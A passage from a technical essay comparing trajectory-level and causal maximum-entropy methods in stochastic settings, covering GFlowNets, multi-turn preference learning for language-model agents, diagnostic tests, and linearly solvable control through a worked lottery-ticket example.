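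Decomposability is a separate condition that can fail even when transitions are deterministic. It requires that any two states be linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow from a common state. A chequered grid where every move goes to an adjacent cell fails this condition, because every move changes the colour. With a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting 1 from the reward of every white cell and adding 0.9 to that of every black cell leaves behaviour unchanged, because the changes cancel along any route except for a constant set by the starting colour. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two rewards. Adding an action that stays put removes the ambiguity.

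### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object such as a molecule step by step and aims to finish with each object x in proportion to a positive reward R(x). If R is the exponential of a payoff, this is the exponential distribution over paths again. In the simplest case, where each object has only one route to it, the "trajectory balance" condition requires that

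Z × (product of the action terms) = R(x)

for every complete path, and training minimises the squared difference between the logs of the two sides.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* that such methods assume deterministic transitions. In their small example with random transitions, standard training ends in two states with probabilities 5/12 and 7/12, instead of the 1/3 and 2/3 that match the rewards. They fix this by splitting each transition into two steps. The agent first picks an action, and the environment then draws the next state with probability P(s'|s,a). A learned model estimates this probability, which enters the balance condition as an extra factor.

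Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games*, object that no policy can satisfy the new condition in some environments. The ticket example is one of them. If F is the "flow" through the ticket (Z times the probability of buying), the condition requires 0.1 × F = e⁵ after a win and 0.9 × F = e⁰ after a loss, so F would have to be both about 1,484 and about 1.1. Expected flow networks instead require the flow into a random draw to equal the average of the flows out of it.

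The ticket example shows how these rules differ when outcomes are random. If next states are sampled at their true probabilities, minimizing squared error on logs sets log F to the average of the values the condition requires after wins and after losses.

| Training rule | Flow through the ticket | Probability of buying | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trajectory balance | exp(0.5) = 1.65 | 0.378 | Causal entropy |
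| Stochastic GFlowNet | exp(0.825) = 2.28 | 0.456 | Enforced path entropy |
| Expected flow network | 15.74 | 0.853 | Path posterior |
| The stated goal, proportional to R | 149.4 | 0.982 | Free path entropy |

The rule with no treatment of chance at all gives the causal policy, because its loss averages log R over the draws. By its own standard it has failed, since the goal is to win in 98% of episodes, which no ticket buyer can do. (For longer episodes the first two matches are only approximate, because training also adjusts the policy and the flows after the draw to absorb some of the error.)

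Jiralerspong and colleagues also warn that when the condition can't hold, the answer depends on the training data. If a replay memory oversampled wins until they made up half of the ticket records, the stochastic GFlowNet would buy 94% of the time. Expected flow networks avoid this because their condition always has exactly one solution. One way to train them introduces an extra distribution, Q(s'|s) = F(s') × P(s'|s) / F(s), which is the formula for the posterior dynamics. For the ticket, it gives a 94% chance of winning.

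Whether averaging R is optimistic depends on which quantity the user cares about. If a protein with R = 10 is worth ten times as much as one with R = 1, averaging R is correct, and the agent is risk-neutral. In the games that Jiralerspong and colleagues study, however, the basic rewards are e^λ for a win, 1 for a draw and e^−λ for a loss, so wins and losses cancel on the log scale. With λ = 5, a move that wins one time in ten and otherwise loses has an average R of 14.85, compared with 1 for a certain draw, so an agent choosing between them gambles 94% of the time. The trained agents nevertheless found more than 80% of the optimal moves in Connect-4 and beat AlphaZero in tournaments. Self-play probably helps, because an improving opponent makes fewer of the blunders that such gambles depend on.

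In gridworld tests by Pan and colleagues, the environment replaced the agent's move with a random one up to a set fraction of the time. Their method matched the target distribution better than standard GFlowNets, and still did so as the noise increased. A version that used whole trajectories did worse than one that used single transitions, and the researchers attributed this to higher variance.

### Tokens are choices, replies are chance

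A language model fits the same framework. In *From r to Q* (2024), the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token appended. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same description, with a reward only when the model produces its end-of-sequence token. Sampling makes the text unpredictable, but that randomness comes from the policy, since the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

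Fine-tuning usually maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The optimum for a prompt x and a response y is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β)

This is a path-level exponential, with the reference model as the prior over actions and β as the temperature. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly in 10% of its responses, a correct answer has a reward of 5, and β is 1. The optimal model then answers correctly 94% of the time. The same calculation wrongly gave the ticket a 94% chance of winning, but it is valid here because the model chooses every token that makes the answer correct.

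Tools and users change this. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) says that transitions remain deterministic if the tool introduces no randomness. A calculator introduces none, but a live search engine, an unreliable server or a person may. If a developer weights whole transcripts by exponentiated reward and trains the model to copy them, the policy gets credit for lucky replies from tools or users. With a tool that behaves like the ticket, the policy would make the risky call 85% of the time.

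Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what goes wrong in preference learning. They start from a correct causal backup, in which a tool call's value is the expected value of the state after the reply. Then they ask what this implies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. DPO relies on being able to write a response's reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. For a transcript with several turns, they find

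reward = η × Σ log(π/π_ref) + V(start) + C

where the sum covers only the agent's actions, η plays the role of β, and

C = Σ [V(state after the reply) − E[V(state after the reply)]]

C measures luck, or how much better the replies were than the agent could have expected. For the ticket, C is 4.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. When two transcripts share a prompt, V(start) cancels but C doesn't. Their multi-turn loss leaves C out. They state that the loss is valid only when replies are deterministic, and that it is biased when a human or another model writes them.

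The bias can favour choices that usually do better but occasionally do much worse, as well as long shots. DPO assumes that a transcript's chance of being preferred is a logistic function of the difference in reward, which flattens out when the difference is large. DPO is therefore affected far more by how often a choice did better than by how much. The table adds a "script" that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, for an average of −0.2. It assumes a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and unlimited comparisons with Safe.

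| Method | Chooses the ticket | Chooses the script |
|---|---|---|
| Causal policy | 0.378 | 0.231 |
| Copying transcripts weighted by exponentiated reward | 0.853 | 0.710 |
| Multi-turn DPO without C | 0.340 | 0.658 |

Multi-turn DPO slightly undervalues the ticket, because the ticket loses nine comparisons in ten. But it ranks the script above Safe, because the script usually wins by a little and a rare disaster counts as only one more lost comparison. Overrating the script seems to me the more worrying error for an agent that can delete files or send money.

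With C restored, both comparisons lead to the causal policy. After a winning ticket, the reward difference from Safe is 4, and subtracting 4.5 leaves −0.5. After a losing one, it is −1, and subtracting −0.5 also leaves −0.5. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating C with a learned value network and using it as a margin in the loss, but leave this for future work. They don't need C for their own problem, since the output of a Python program in a maths problem normally depends only on the code. Their method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

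In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) derive a loss for language models from a condition that must hold along every possible path, and they claim in a footnote that their results generally hold for random transitions too. Their one-step equations do extend to random transitions if we average over the next state, but the path condition doesn't. It sets the soft value, relative to the reference model, equal to the reward minus the log-probability ratios of the actions. Winning and losing tickets involve the same action and the same ratio but have rewards of 5 and 0, so no policy can satisfy the condition for both. For a single purchase this does little harm, because minimizing the squared error still finds the causal policy, although the loss can't reach zero. In longer conversations, the fit can distort later choices to compensate for earlier luck.

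*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) handles this better. Its algorithm, REFUEL, stops a conversation at a random turn, samples two replies from that point, and plays both conversations to the end. It then fits the difference in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference in final reward, using squared error. The user's later behaviour makes each reward difference noisy, but the fit averages over this noise before the exponential turns values into probabilities. For the ticket, the average difference is −0.5, which is correct. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) also bases its multi-turn extension on expected long-term outcomes, but implements only the single-turn version.

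### Choosing the best transcript

Some methods keep the best of several attempts. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a model on ten kinds of text game, including twenty questions, customer service and a bandit problem. They sample several transcripts of each task and pair the one that succeeds in the fewest turns with a random worse one. They train the model by combining imitation of the better transcript with multi-turn DPO. The loss includes only the agent's tokens and has no term for luck.

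In the ticket example, this rule becomes more optimistic as the number of sampled episodes grows. If the agent starts by buying the ticket half the time, the best episode includes a purchase 24% of the time with five samples, 64% with 20, and 99% with 100.

The replies don't even need to be random. In twenty questions, a fixed secret determines every answer, but the agent doesn't know the secret. Suppose it is one of eight words. Halving the list always takes four turns, three for questions and one for the guess. Guessing one word after another takes 4.5 turns on average, but succeeds within three turns in three games out of eight. If each of 20 transcripts uses one of the two strategies at random, the shortest transcript comes from a lucky guesser 98% of the time. So the reply has to be predictable from what the agent has already seen, which is a stricter condition than the tool being deterministic.

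Tajwar and colleagues still report that their trained models do better on unseen kinds of task, so any bias from the selection didn't cancel the benefit. A simple safeguard would be to score each strategy by its average over many secrets before selecting the best.

### How developers train agents now

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a major way of training language-model agents for coding, research and web use. Many of these methods assign one reward to a whole trajectory, but that alone doesn't make them trajectory-level maximum entropy methods. Whether they are depends on how the update uses the reward.

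In an ordinary policy gradient, the reward enters linearly. Each transcript pushes the probabilities of its actions up or down in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. If the agent buys a ticket in half the episodes, the average reward is 0.75. With that as the baseline, a win pushes the probability of buying up by 4.25 and a loss pushes it down by 0.75. Losses are nine times as common as wins, so the average push is −0.25. Luck therefore makes learning noisy but doesn't change its average direction. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that this noise is a problem in practice, because agents can't fully control their environments and transcript-level estimates become less stable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that spreading one final reward evenly over all the turns discards the evidence about which turn earned it.

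A common refinement does change the direction. As *Turn-PPO* describes it, the method samples a group of transcripts for each question, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. In groups of eight with four scripts and four Safe choices, the script's average push is −0.6 without the division and +0.53 with it. The sign changes because a group that contains a disaster has a large standard deviation, so the division shrinks the pushes from the groups that provide evidence against the script.

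Most of these differences are hard to detect with a pass-or-fail reward. When every episode ends in 0 or 1, as in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an action with a higher chance of success also has the higher average reward, the higher log-mean-exp value and the better record in comparisons. So for a single choice, none of the methods above would rank two actions in the wrong order. They can misrank actions when the reward includes partial credit, a time penalty or a large penalty for damage.

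That paper also defines the probability of a transcript as the causally conditioned probability of the actions, P(A||S), in Massey and Kramer's sense. Tokens from the environment enter the context, but their probabilities aren't counted. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), the Search-R1 system likewise masks the text it retrieves, to stabilise learning. Without a mask, training on good transcripts also teaches the model to write the environment's favourable replies itself. But masking alone doesn't make a method causal. The dynamics cancel out of the multi-turn DPO loss with or without a mask, and the loss is still biased because the reward includes the effects of luck.

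Filters need the same scrutiny. *Thinking by Doing* (2025) describes two methods. One stabilises training by excluding transcripts with "void turns", which the paper links to tool feedback. The other, GRPO-RoC, resamples correct transcripts to reduce noise from code tools. If a tool's failures are partly random and failed calls are more likely to be removed, filtering has the same effect as deleting losing tickets and makes the tool look more reliable than it is.

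### Asking a model for a high return

Some sequence models learn from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the history so far and the episode's total return. At run time, the user asks for a high return. In the ticket problem, asking for 5 has the same effect as copying only the episodes that paid 5, so the model always buys the ticket and earns 0.5 on average. If the user asks for 1, the model takes Safe and earns 1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba, 2022) analyses this failure and presents a repair, which groups episodes by features that carry no information about the environment's randomness and replaces each episode's return with its group's average. Every ticket episode is then labelled 0.5 and every Safe episode 1, so asking for the highest label leads to Safe.

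### Tests to run

When the code is too complicated to read, or nobody will share it, you can still tell which version an algorithm uses from its behaviour. The table gives the results for an algorithm that has learned the ticket problem perfectly.

| Test | Path posterior | Enforced path entropy | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value minus policy entropy, and the return earned | 2.50 and 0.57 | 0.92 and 0.77 | 0.81 and 0.81 |
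| Share of tickets that win in the model | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ticket purchases at temperature 1, then at 0.1 | 0.85, almost 1 | 0.46, 0.009 | 0.38, 0.007 |
| Choosing a noisy copy of Safe over Safe | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The first test compares predicted and realised returns. It needs little data when the optimism is severe, and ten episodes would usually reveal the gap in the first column. Ordinary learning errors can also produce a gap, because they often make networks overestimate values. To check for this, the ticket can be replaced with a certain payment of 0.5. All three versions should then buy 37.8% of the time and predict their returns correctly. A gap that remains must have a cause other than random outcomes.

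The second test compares transition frequencies in the model with true ones. An algorithm without an explicit model has no such frequencies to inspect, but a method that copies weighted or selected transcripts has an equivalent. Collect all the cases in which the agent made the same call in the same situation, and compare the share of good replies before and after weighting. A rise means that the training data contain better luck than the agent will have. (The comparison is less useful for policy gradients, whose positive and negative pushes are supposed to average out.)

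The third test adds a gamble with a lower average payoff than a safe alternative and lowers the temperature. A causal agent stops taking the gamble, while an optimistic one settles on it. The reward must be graded, because a pass-or-fail reward would hide the difference. The script is worth running as well as the ticket, because a method can pass on rare prizes and fail on rare disasters, as multi-turn DPO does.

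The last test adds a transition with worthless randomness, such as a second version of Safe that also gives a reward of 1 but ends at random in one of 100 equivalent states. Only an agent that gets a bonus for unpredictable outcomes will prefer it. The path posterior passes this test despite being optimistic, so the gamble is still needed to detect optimism.

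## Deciding when the trajectory-level version is appropriate

The tests above can show that an algorithm uses the path posterior, but not that using it is a mistake. Whole-path inference does little harm when little depends on chance. It is also the correct way to explain a known outcome and to plan for an agent that can change the odds at a penalty. Sometimes a modeller wants the optimism that whole-path inference produces.

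### How much randomness is tolerable

When each action has only one possible result, the two versions agree exactly. When results vary, the difference between the versions depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. If this spread is small compared with the temperature α, the earlier approximation for exponential utility applies with κ = 1/α, so the log-mean-exp value exceeds the average by about Var(V)/(2α). For any spread, the excess is at most R²/(8α) by Hoeffding's lemma, where R is the difference in value between the best and worst possible next states.

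The table applies both formulas to gambles from earlier sections. The temperature is 1 except in the second row.

| Gamble | Half-variance estimate | True excess | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a good machine | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Ticket at temperature 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Ticket | 1.13 | 2.26 | 3.13 |
| Script (2 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20) | 21.8 | 2.09 | 60.5 |
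| One-in-a-million chance of 20 | 0.0002 | 6.19 | 50 |

The estimate works well for the machine but not for the ticket. The ticket's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25, which gives an estimate of 1.13, half the true excess. Adding more terms from the expansion doesn't fix this, because the third-order term raises the estimate to 2.63 and the fourth-order term raises it to 3.70. The estimate is ten times too high for the script and far too low for the one-in-a-million prize. Underestimating is the dangerous error, because a modeller who relied on the estimate would conclude that the randomness didn't matter.

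The upper limit also shows how much spread is safe. Suppose there are N random draws between a decision and the end of the episode, and no draw changes the soft value by more than R. The excesses add up to at most N × R²/(8α), so the log-odds of choosing one action over another change by at most N × R²/(8α²). A change of x in the log-odds changes the probability of choosing between two actions by at most x/4. To keep that probability within one percentage point of the causal answer, it is therefore enough that

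R ≤ 0.57α/√N

At a temperature of 1, R can be at most 0.57 with one draw and 0.057 with a hundred. The machine's spread is 0.60, just over the one-draw limit, and the probability of keeping the machine changed by 0.7 percentage points. The ticket's spread is 5, far above that limit.

### Five kinds of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues approached the same question by comparing four standard kinds of inference with what they call planning inference, to see which of the four can plan. Their risk parameter λ plays the same role as κ earlier, so λ = 1 means averaging exponentiated rewards and λ near 0 means averaging the rewards themselves. The last two columns give each method's value for the ticket problem.

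| Inference | What it finds | λ = 1 | λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The sum over all actions and outcomes | 2.92 | No finite limit |
| Planning | The best policy, averaging over outcomes | 2.76 | 1 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed list of actions, averaging over outcomes | 2.76 | 1 |
| MAP (maximum a posteriori) | The single best path | 2.70 | 1 |
| Marginal, uniform prior | The average over random actions and outcomes | 2.22 | 0.75 |

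These methods differ only in their entropy terms. Planning includes the entropy of transitions, marginal inference includes the entropy of both transitions and actions, and MAP includes no entropy. With a uniform prior, marginal inference subtracts the log of the number of actions at each step. Marginal MAP subtracts the mutual information between states and actions from the planning entropy, which removes any benefit from reacting to what happens.

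Comparing these terms shows that, for every problem, marginal inference has the highest value, followed by planning and then marginal MAP. MAP and uniform-prior marginal inference are never above marginal MAP, but either can be higher than the other. In a deterministic environment, planning, marginal MAP and MAP have equal values.

With a single purchase, the agent has nothing to react to, so planning and marginal MAP also tie for the ticket. They differ if the agent sees a fair coin land and then earns 1 for naming the side it sees. A policy can respond to the coin and always win, while a fixed plan wins half the time. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that a tighter lower bound usually means better plans, which would make marginal MAP the best of the standard methods. But computing marginal MAP exactly is intractable even for an ordinary MDP. The ordering also compares values at the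 same λ, so it doesn't show whether a method is optimistic, and even exact planning buys the ticket at λ = 1.

### What the planning experiments measured

Their own algorithm, value belief propagation, passes messages between variables to approximate planning inference when a state has too many parts to list every combination. In an ordinary MDP it reduces to value iteration and is exact.

The 5,000 small problems described earlier each had two actions and four time steps. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues measured randomness by the average entropy of the transitions, scaled from 0 to 1. Value belief propagation was the best approximate method when randomness was high, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when it was low.

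The six planning-competition domains each had ten problems of 40 steps. The new method's advantage over the strongest earlier method, a form of marginal MAP, was clearest in the two most random domains, Game of Life (average randomness 0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23). Both values are well below the levels at which the new method dominated the small problems.

Another test shows what goes wrong when a planner can't anticipate that it will be able to react to what happens. The agent has to be at a goal position at the end of the episode, and it can adjust a knob that controls how precisely it moves. At the highest setting it can move to any position, but the right move depends on where it is. At the lowest setting every move leads to the goal, but the reward falls from 1 to 0.33. Value belief propagation kept the setting high and earned 1. The marginal MAP method spent its first five moves turning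 the knob down and earned 0.33, even though it could replan at every step. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13.

These results are good evidence that reacting matters more as randomness increases. They are weaker evidence about optimism, because entropy doesn't depend on the rewards. A fair coin that gives a reward of 1 on either side has a randomness of 1 on this scale and makes no difference to the path posterior's value. The one-in-a-million prize has a randomness of about 0.00002 and an excess value of 6.19.

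An appendix examines an older technique, planning in hindsight, which samples all the random draws in advance, finds the best plan for each sample and averages the results. This is also optimistic, but because the planner sees the draws, not because it changes their odds. For the ticket, it gives an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, while the best real policy averages only 1.

Nuijten and colleagues later compared marginal inference with a version of the planning correction. In DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door while seeing only nearby squares, marginal inference succeeded in 4% of 100 episodes and the corrected version in 89%. The agent's moves are reliable, but it is uncertain where the key and door are. A modeller deciding whether a problem is deterministic therefore has to treat facts hidden from the agent as random.

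The correction didn't always help. In a maze based on the knob problem, but with the correct goal hidden, marginal inference always chose the safe option, which yielded 0.33. The corrected version averaged only 0.18 because it often guessed the goal without first checking a cue that would have revealed it.

### Exact for which objective?

A result in another appendix seems to support the path posterior. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that marginal inference is exact for a generalised form of maximum-entropy planning, however random the environment is. The objective is the one Ito and Kashima studied, with λ in place of κ and a weight of α = 1/λ on the log π terms. With that weight, the policy's probabilities cancel, as they do at the κ = 1 end of Ito and Kashima's range. At λ = 1, an agent that buys the ticket 1% of the time and one that buys it 99% of the time both score 2.92, the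 value that marginal inference gives.

So marginal inference is exact, but its objective averages exponentiated rewards and is therefore already risk-seeking. The theorem doesn't contradict the objection that the path posterior is optimistic and so gives the wrong policy for someone who wants a high *average* reward.

The same appendix proves that we get the causal policy either by letting λ approach 0 while keeping α fixed, or by keeping λ = 1/α and fixing the dynamics, as Levine does.

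### Explaining a known outcome

Suppose a shopper buys a ticket half the time, and a friend outside hears a cheer. The shopper cheers 90% of the time after a win, 30% after taking Safe and 5% after a loss. The probabilities of each ending together with a cheer are then

- Safe: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- Ticket, win: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- Ticket, lose: 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225

Given the cheer, there is a 31% chance that the shopper bought a ticket and, if so, a 67% chance that the ticket won. Whole-path inference is appropriate here because the draw has already happened and the cheer is evidence about it, so the friend is right to raise the chance of a win from 10% to 67%. A causal model's forecast would leave the chance at 10% because it doesn't take the cheer into account.

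Todorov points out in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) that the path posterior has the same formula as Bayesian smoothing, which reconstructs a hidden sequence of past states from noisy measurements. The exponentiated reward replaces the measurement's likelihood. When the goal is to explain the past, though, the likelihoods should come from real evidence, such as how often this shopper cheers. Exponentiated rewards would be appropriate only if they happened to match those frequencies.

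The same reasoning applies to a dataset that someone has filtered for success. Snoswell and colleagues' best FrozenLake fits came from such a dataset, and the path posterior describes filtered paths better than it describes the agent that produced them.

Turning the explanation into a policy is safe in one common case, when success is all that matters. Suppose an agent tries two routes equally often, and they succeed 30% and 60% of the time. Two thirds of its successes come from the better route, so copying the successes raises its success rate from 45% to 50%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* treats this as a single update of the existing policy by Bayes' rule. With graded payoffs, however, copying the episodes that paid 5 leads back to always buying the ticket.

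### Paying to change the odds

The path posterior is also the right plan for an agent that can actually change the transition probabilities, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) defines a class of such problems. Each has "passive" dynamics, which are the transition probabilities without any control. The controller can rescale these probabilities however it likes, but it can't make an impossible transition possible.

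In the 2009 paper's simplest example, heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, and forcing tails costs log 2 ≈ 0.69. The best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38.

Todorov explains the KL cost as a system of prices. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. For the ticket, the best prices are 2.24 for a win and −2.76 for a loss. A win leaves the controller with 5 − 2.24 = 2.76, and a loss also leaves it with 2.76, because it receives money when the price is negative. The controller therefore earns exactly the log-mean-exp value in either case, although that value was misleading for an ordinary shopper.

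These problems are also easy to solve because the exponentiated values satisfy a linear equation, with no maximum over actions to compute. Todorov used this to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than with dynamic programming. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* gives a theorem that, for these problems, choosing each transition separately is equivalent to choosing one distribution over whole paths. Causal and trajectory-level planning therefore agree, because the controller chooses the transitions.

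In continuous time, the KL cost can reduce to a common measure of energy. When a controller pushes an object that random forces also push, the cost becomes the squared control force divided by twice the noise variance. The controller is risk-neutral because it minimises an ordinary average cost, yet its value function contains a log-mean-exp. The meaning of a log-mean-exp in code therefore depends on which probabilities the average uses. The formula may be exact if they describe the system before any control and the code includes a separate control cost, but it is optimistic if they describe the results of an action the agent has already chosen. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* replaces the KL cost with a wider family of divergences, which lets a modeller add an attitude to risk explicitly.

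According to Todorov, the main limitation is that the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. The ticket example fails this condition because a shopper cannot influence the draw. The penalty on control also grows when there is little noise, since even a small push then changes the probabilities a lot.

One of these problems can sometimes approximate an ordinary MDP. For a machine with 100 levels of wear, Todorov's approximate repair policy performed 0.9% worse than the best one, while random repairs performed 64% worse. But the method assumes that any state reachable by one action is reachable by all of them, which fails here because taking Safe never wins the prize. In a grid world in the 2006 paper, the approximate costs were also lower than the true ones, because the controller had more freedom than the original agent.

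Models of brains and animals use the same mathematics. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts with mazes in which each action leads to one state, so choosing a transition is the same as choosing an action. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* describes an animal's strategy as controlled transition probabilities, with a KL penalty for departing from passive ones. This is reasonable for changes the animal makes itself, but if the environment causes some of them, the inferred preferences can reflect luck.

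### Optimism on purpose

Rawat calls the path posterior's optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". A designer may still want optimism for exploration, but whether it is useful depends on what the agent is optimistic about.

Experience corrects optimism about unknown odds. If the ticket's chance of winning could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, an optimistic agent assumes 30%, values the ticket at 1.5 and buys it. After enough losses, the highest plausible chance falls below 20%, so the agent values the ticket at less than 1 and returns to Safe. The path posterior is optimistic about draws whose odds are already known, so no number of losses would correct it.

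*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a self-correcting form of optimism about the dynamics. The controller plans to reach informative states under at least one plausible model of the dynamics. It learns from those states if it reaches them, and from the discrepancy if the real path departs from the plan. The controller executes only policies that are safe under every plausible model, so safety doesn't depend on the optimistic model being correct.

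Watson and Peters thought that risk-seeking might help with nonlinear problems, but their experiments don't show that any benefit comes from optimism about noise. On two swing-up tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a pole on a cart, their best controller had lower costs when it ignored the noise during planning than when it accounted for it. They suspect that the inference becomes less accurate as uncertainty increases.

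*Not all uncertainty is alike* gets exploration from the posterior, without an added bonus. The agent scores each option separately, so it doesn't have to track how all the options might drift together. The paper sets the probability of "optimality" with a logistic function of the reward, which levels off at 1, so a huge prize can't dominate. In the ticket problem, an agent using this rule buys 43% of the time instead of 85%. However, the result now depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Subtracting 5 from every payoff leaves the choice unchanged but raises the probability of buying to 76%.

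A designer who wants risk-seeking behaviour can also control how strong it is with a separate β for the random draws, instead of letting the temperature determine it.

### People who expect good luck

A trajectory-level model could also be right for a person who expects good luck, if their confidence grows with the size of the prize. Changing the prize can distinguish this person from someone who thinks a 10% ticket wins 20% of the time, whatever the prize. The table gives the probability of buying a 10% ticket instead of taking Safe.

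| Buyer | Prize of 2 | Prize of 5 | Prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, correct odds | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Causal, believes the odds are 20% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Path posterior | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.999 |

The three buyers are hard to tell apart when the prize is 2, but easy to tell apart when it is 10. Purchases alone can't show whether a buyer of the third kind misjudges the odds or enjoys risk, because an exponential utility produces the same values. Asking the buyer to estimate the odds might distinguish the two. With a prize of 5, a buyer who misjudges the odds would put the chance of winning at 94%, while one who enjoys risk and understands the ticket would say 10%. Without such evidence, the path posterior is a strong assumption about a buyer.

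### A decision procedure

1. **Who or what sets the outcome?** If the agent can change the transition probabilities and its cost is close to a KL divergence, use the trajectory-level version, with the passive dynamics as the reference. If the environment sets the outcome, continue.
2. **What did the agent know at each choice?** Treat everything else as chance, including fixed facts that the agent hadn't discovered. Then find the largest difference in soft value that one draw can make. If it is below 0.57α/√N, either version will do. Don't use the entropy of the draws for this check, or the variance if there are rare prizes.
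3. **Will the result guide action or describe the past?** To explain an episode whose outcome is known, condition on that outcome and use measured likelihoods. To choose an action, or to predict someone else's choice before the draw, use causal entropy. If the agent should seek risk, or the person demonstrably does, add a separate risk parameter and report its value.
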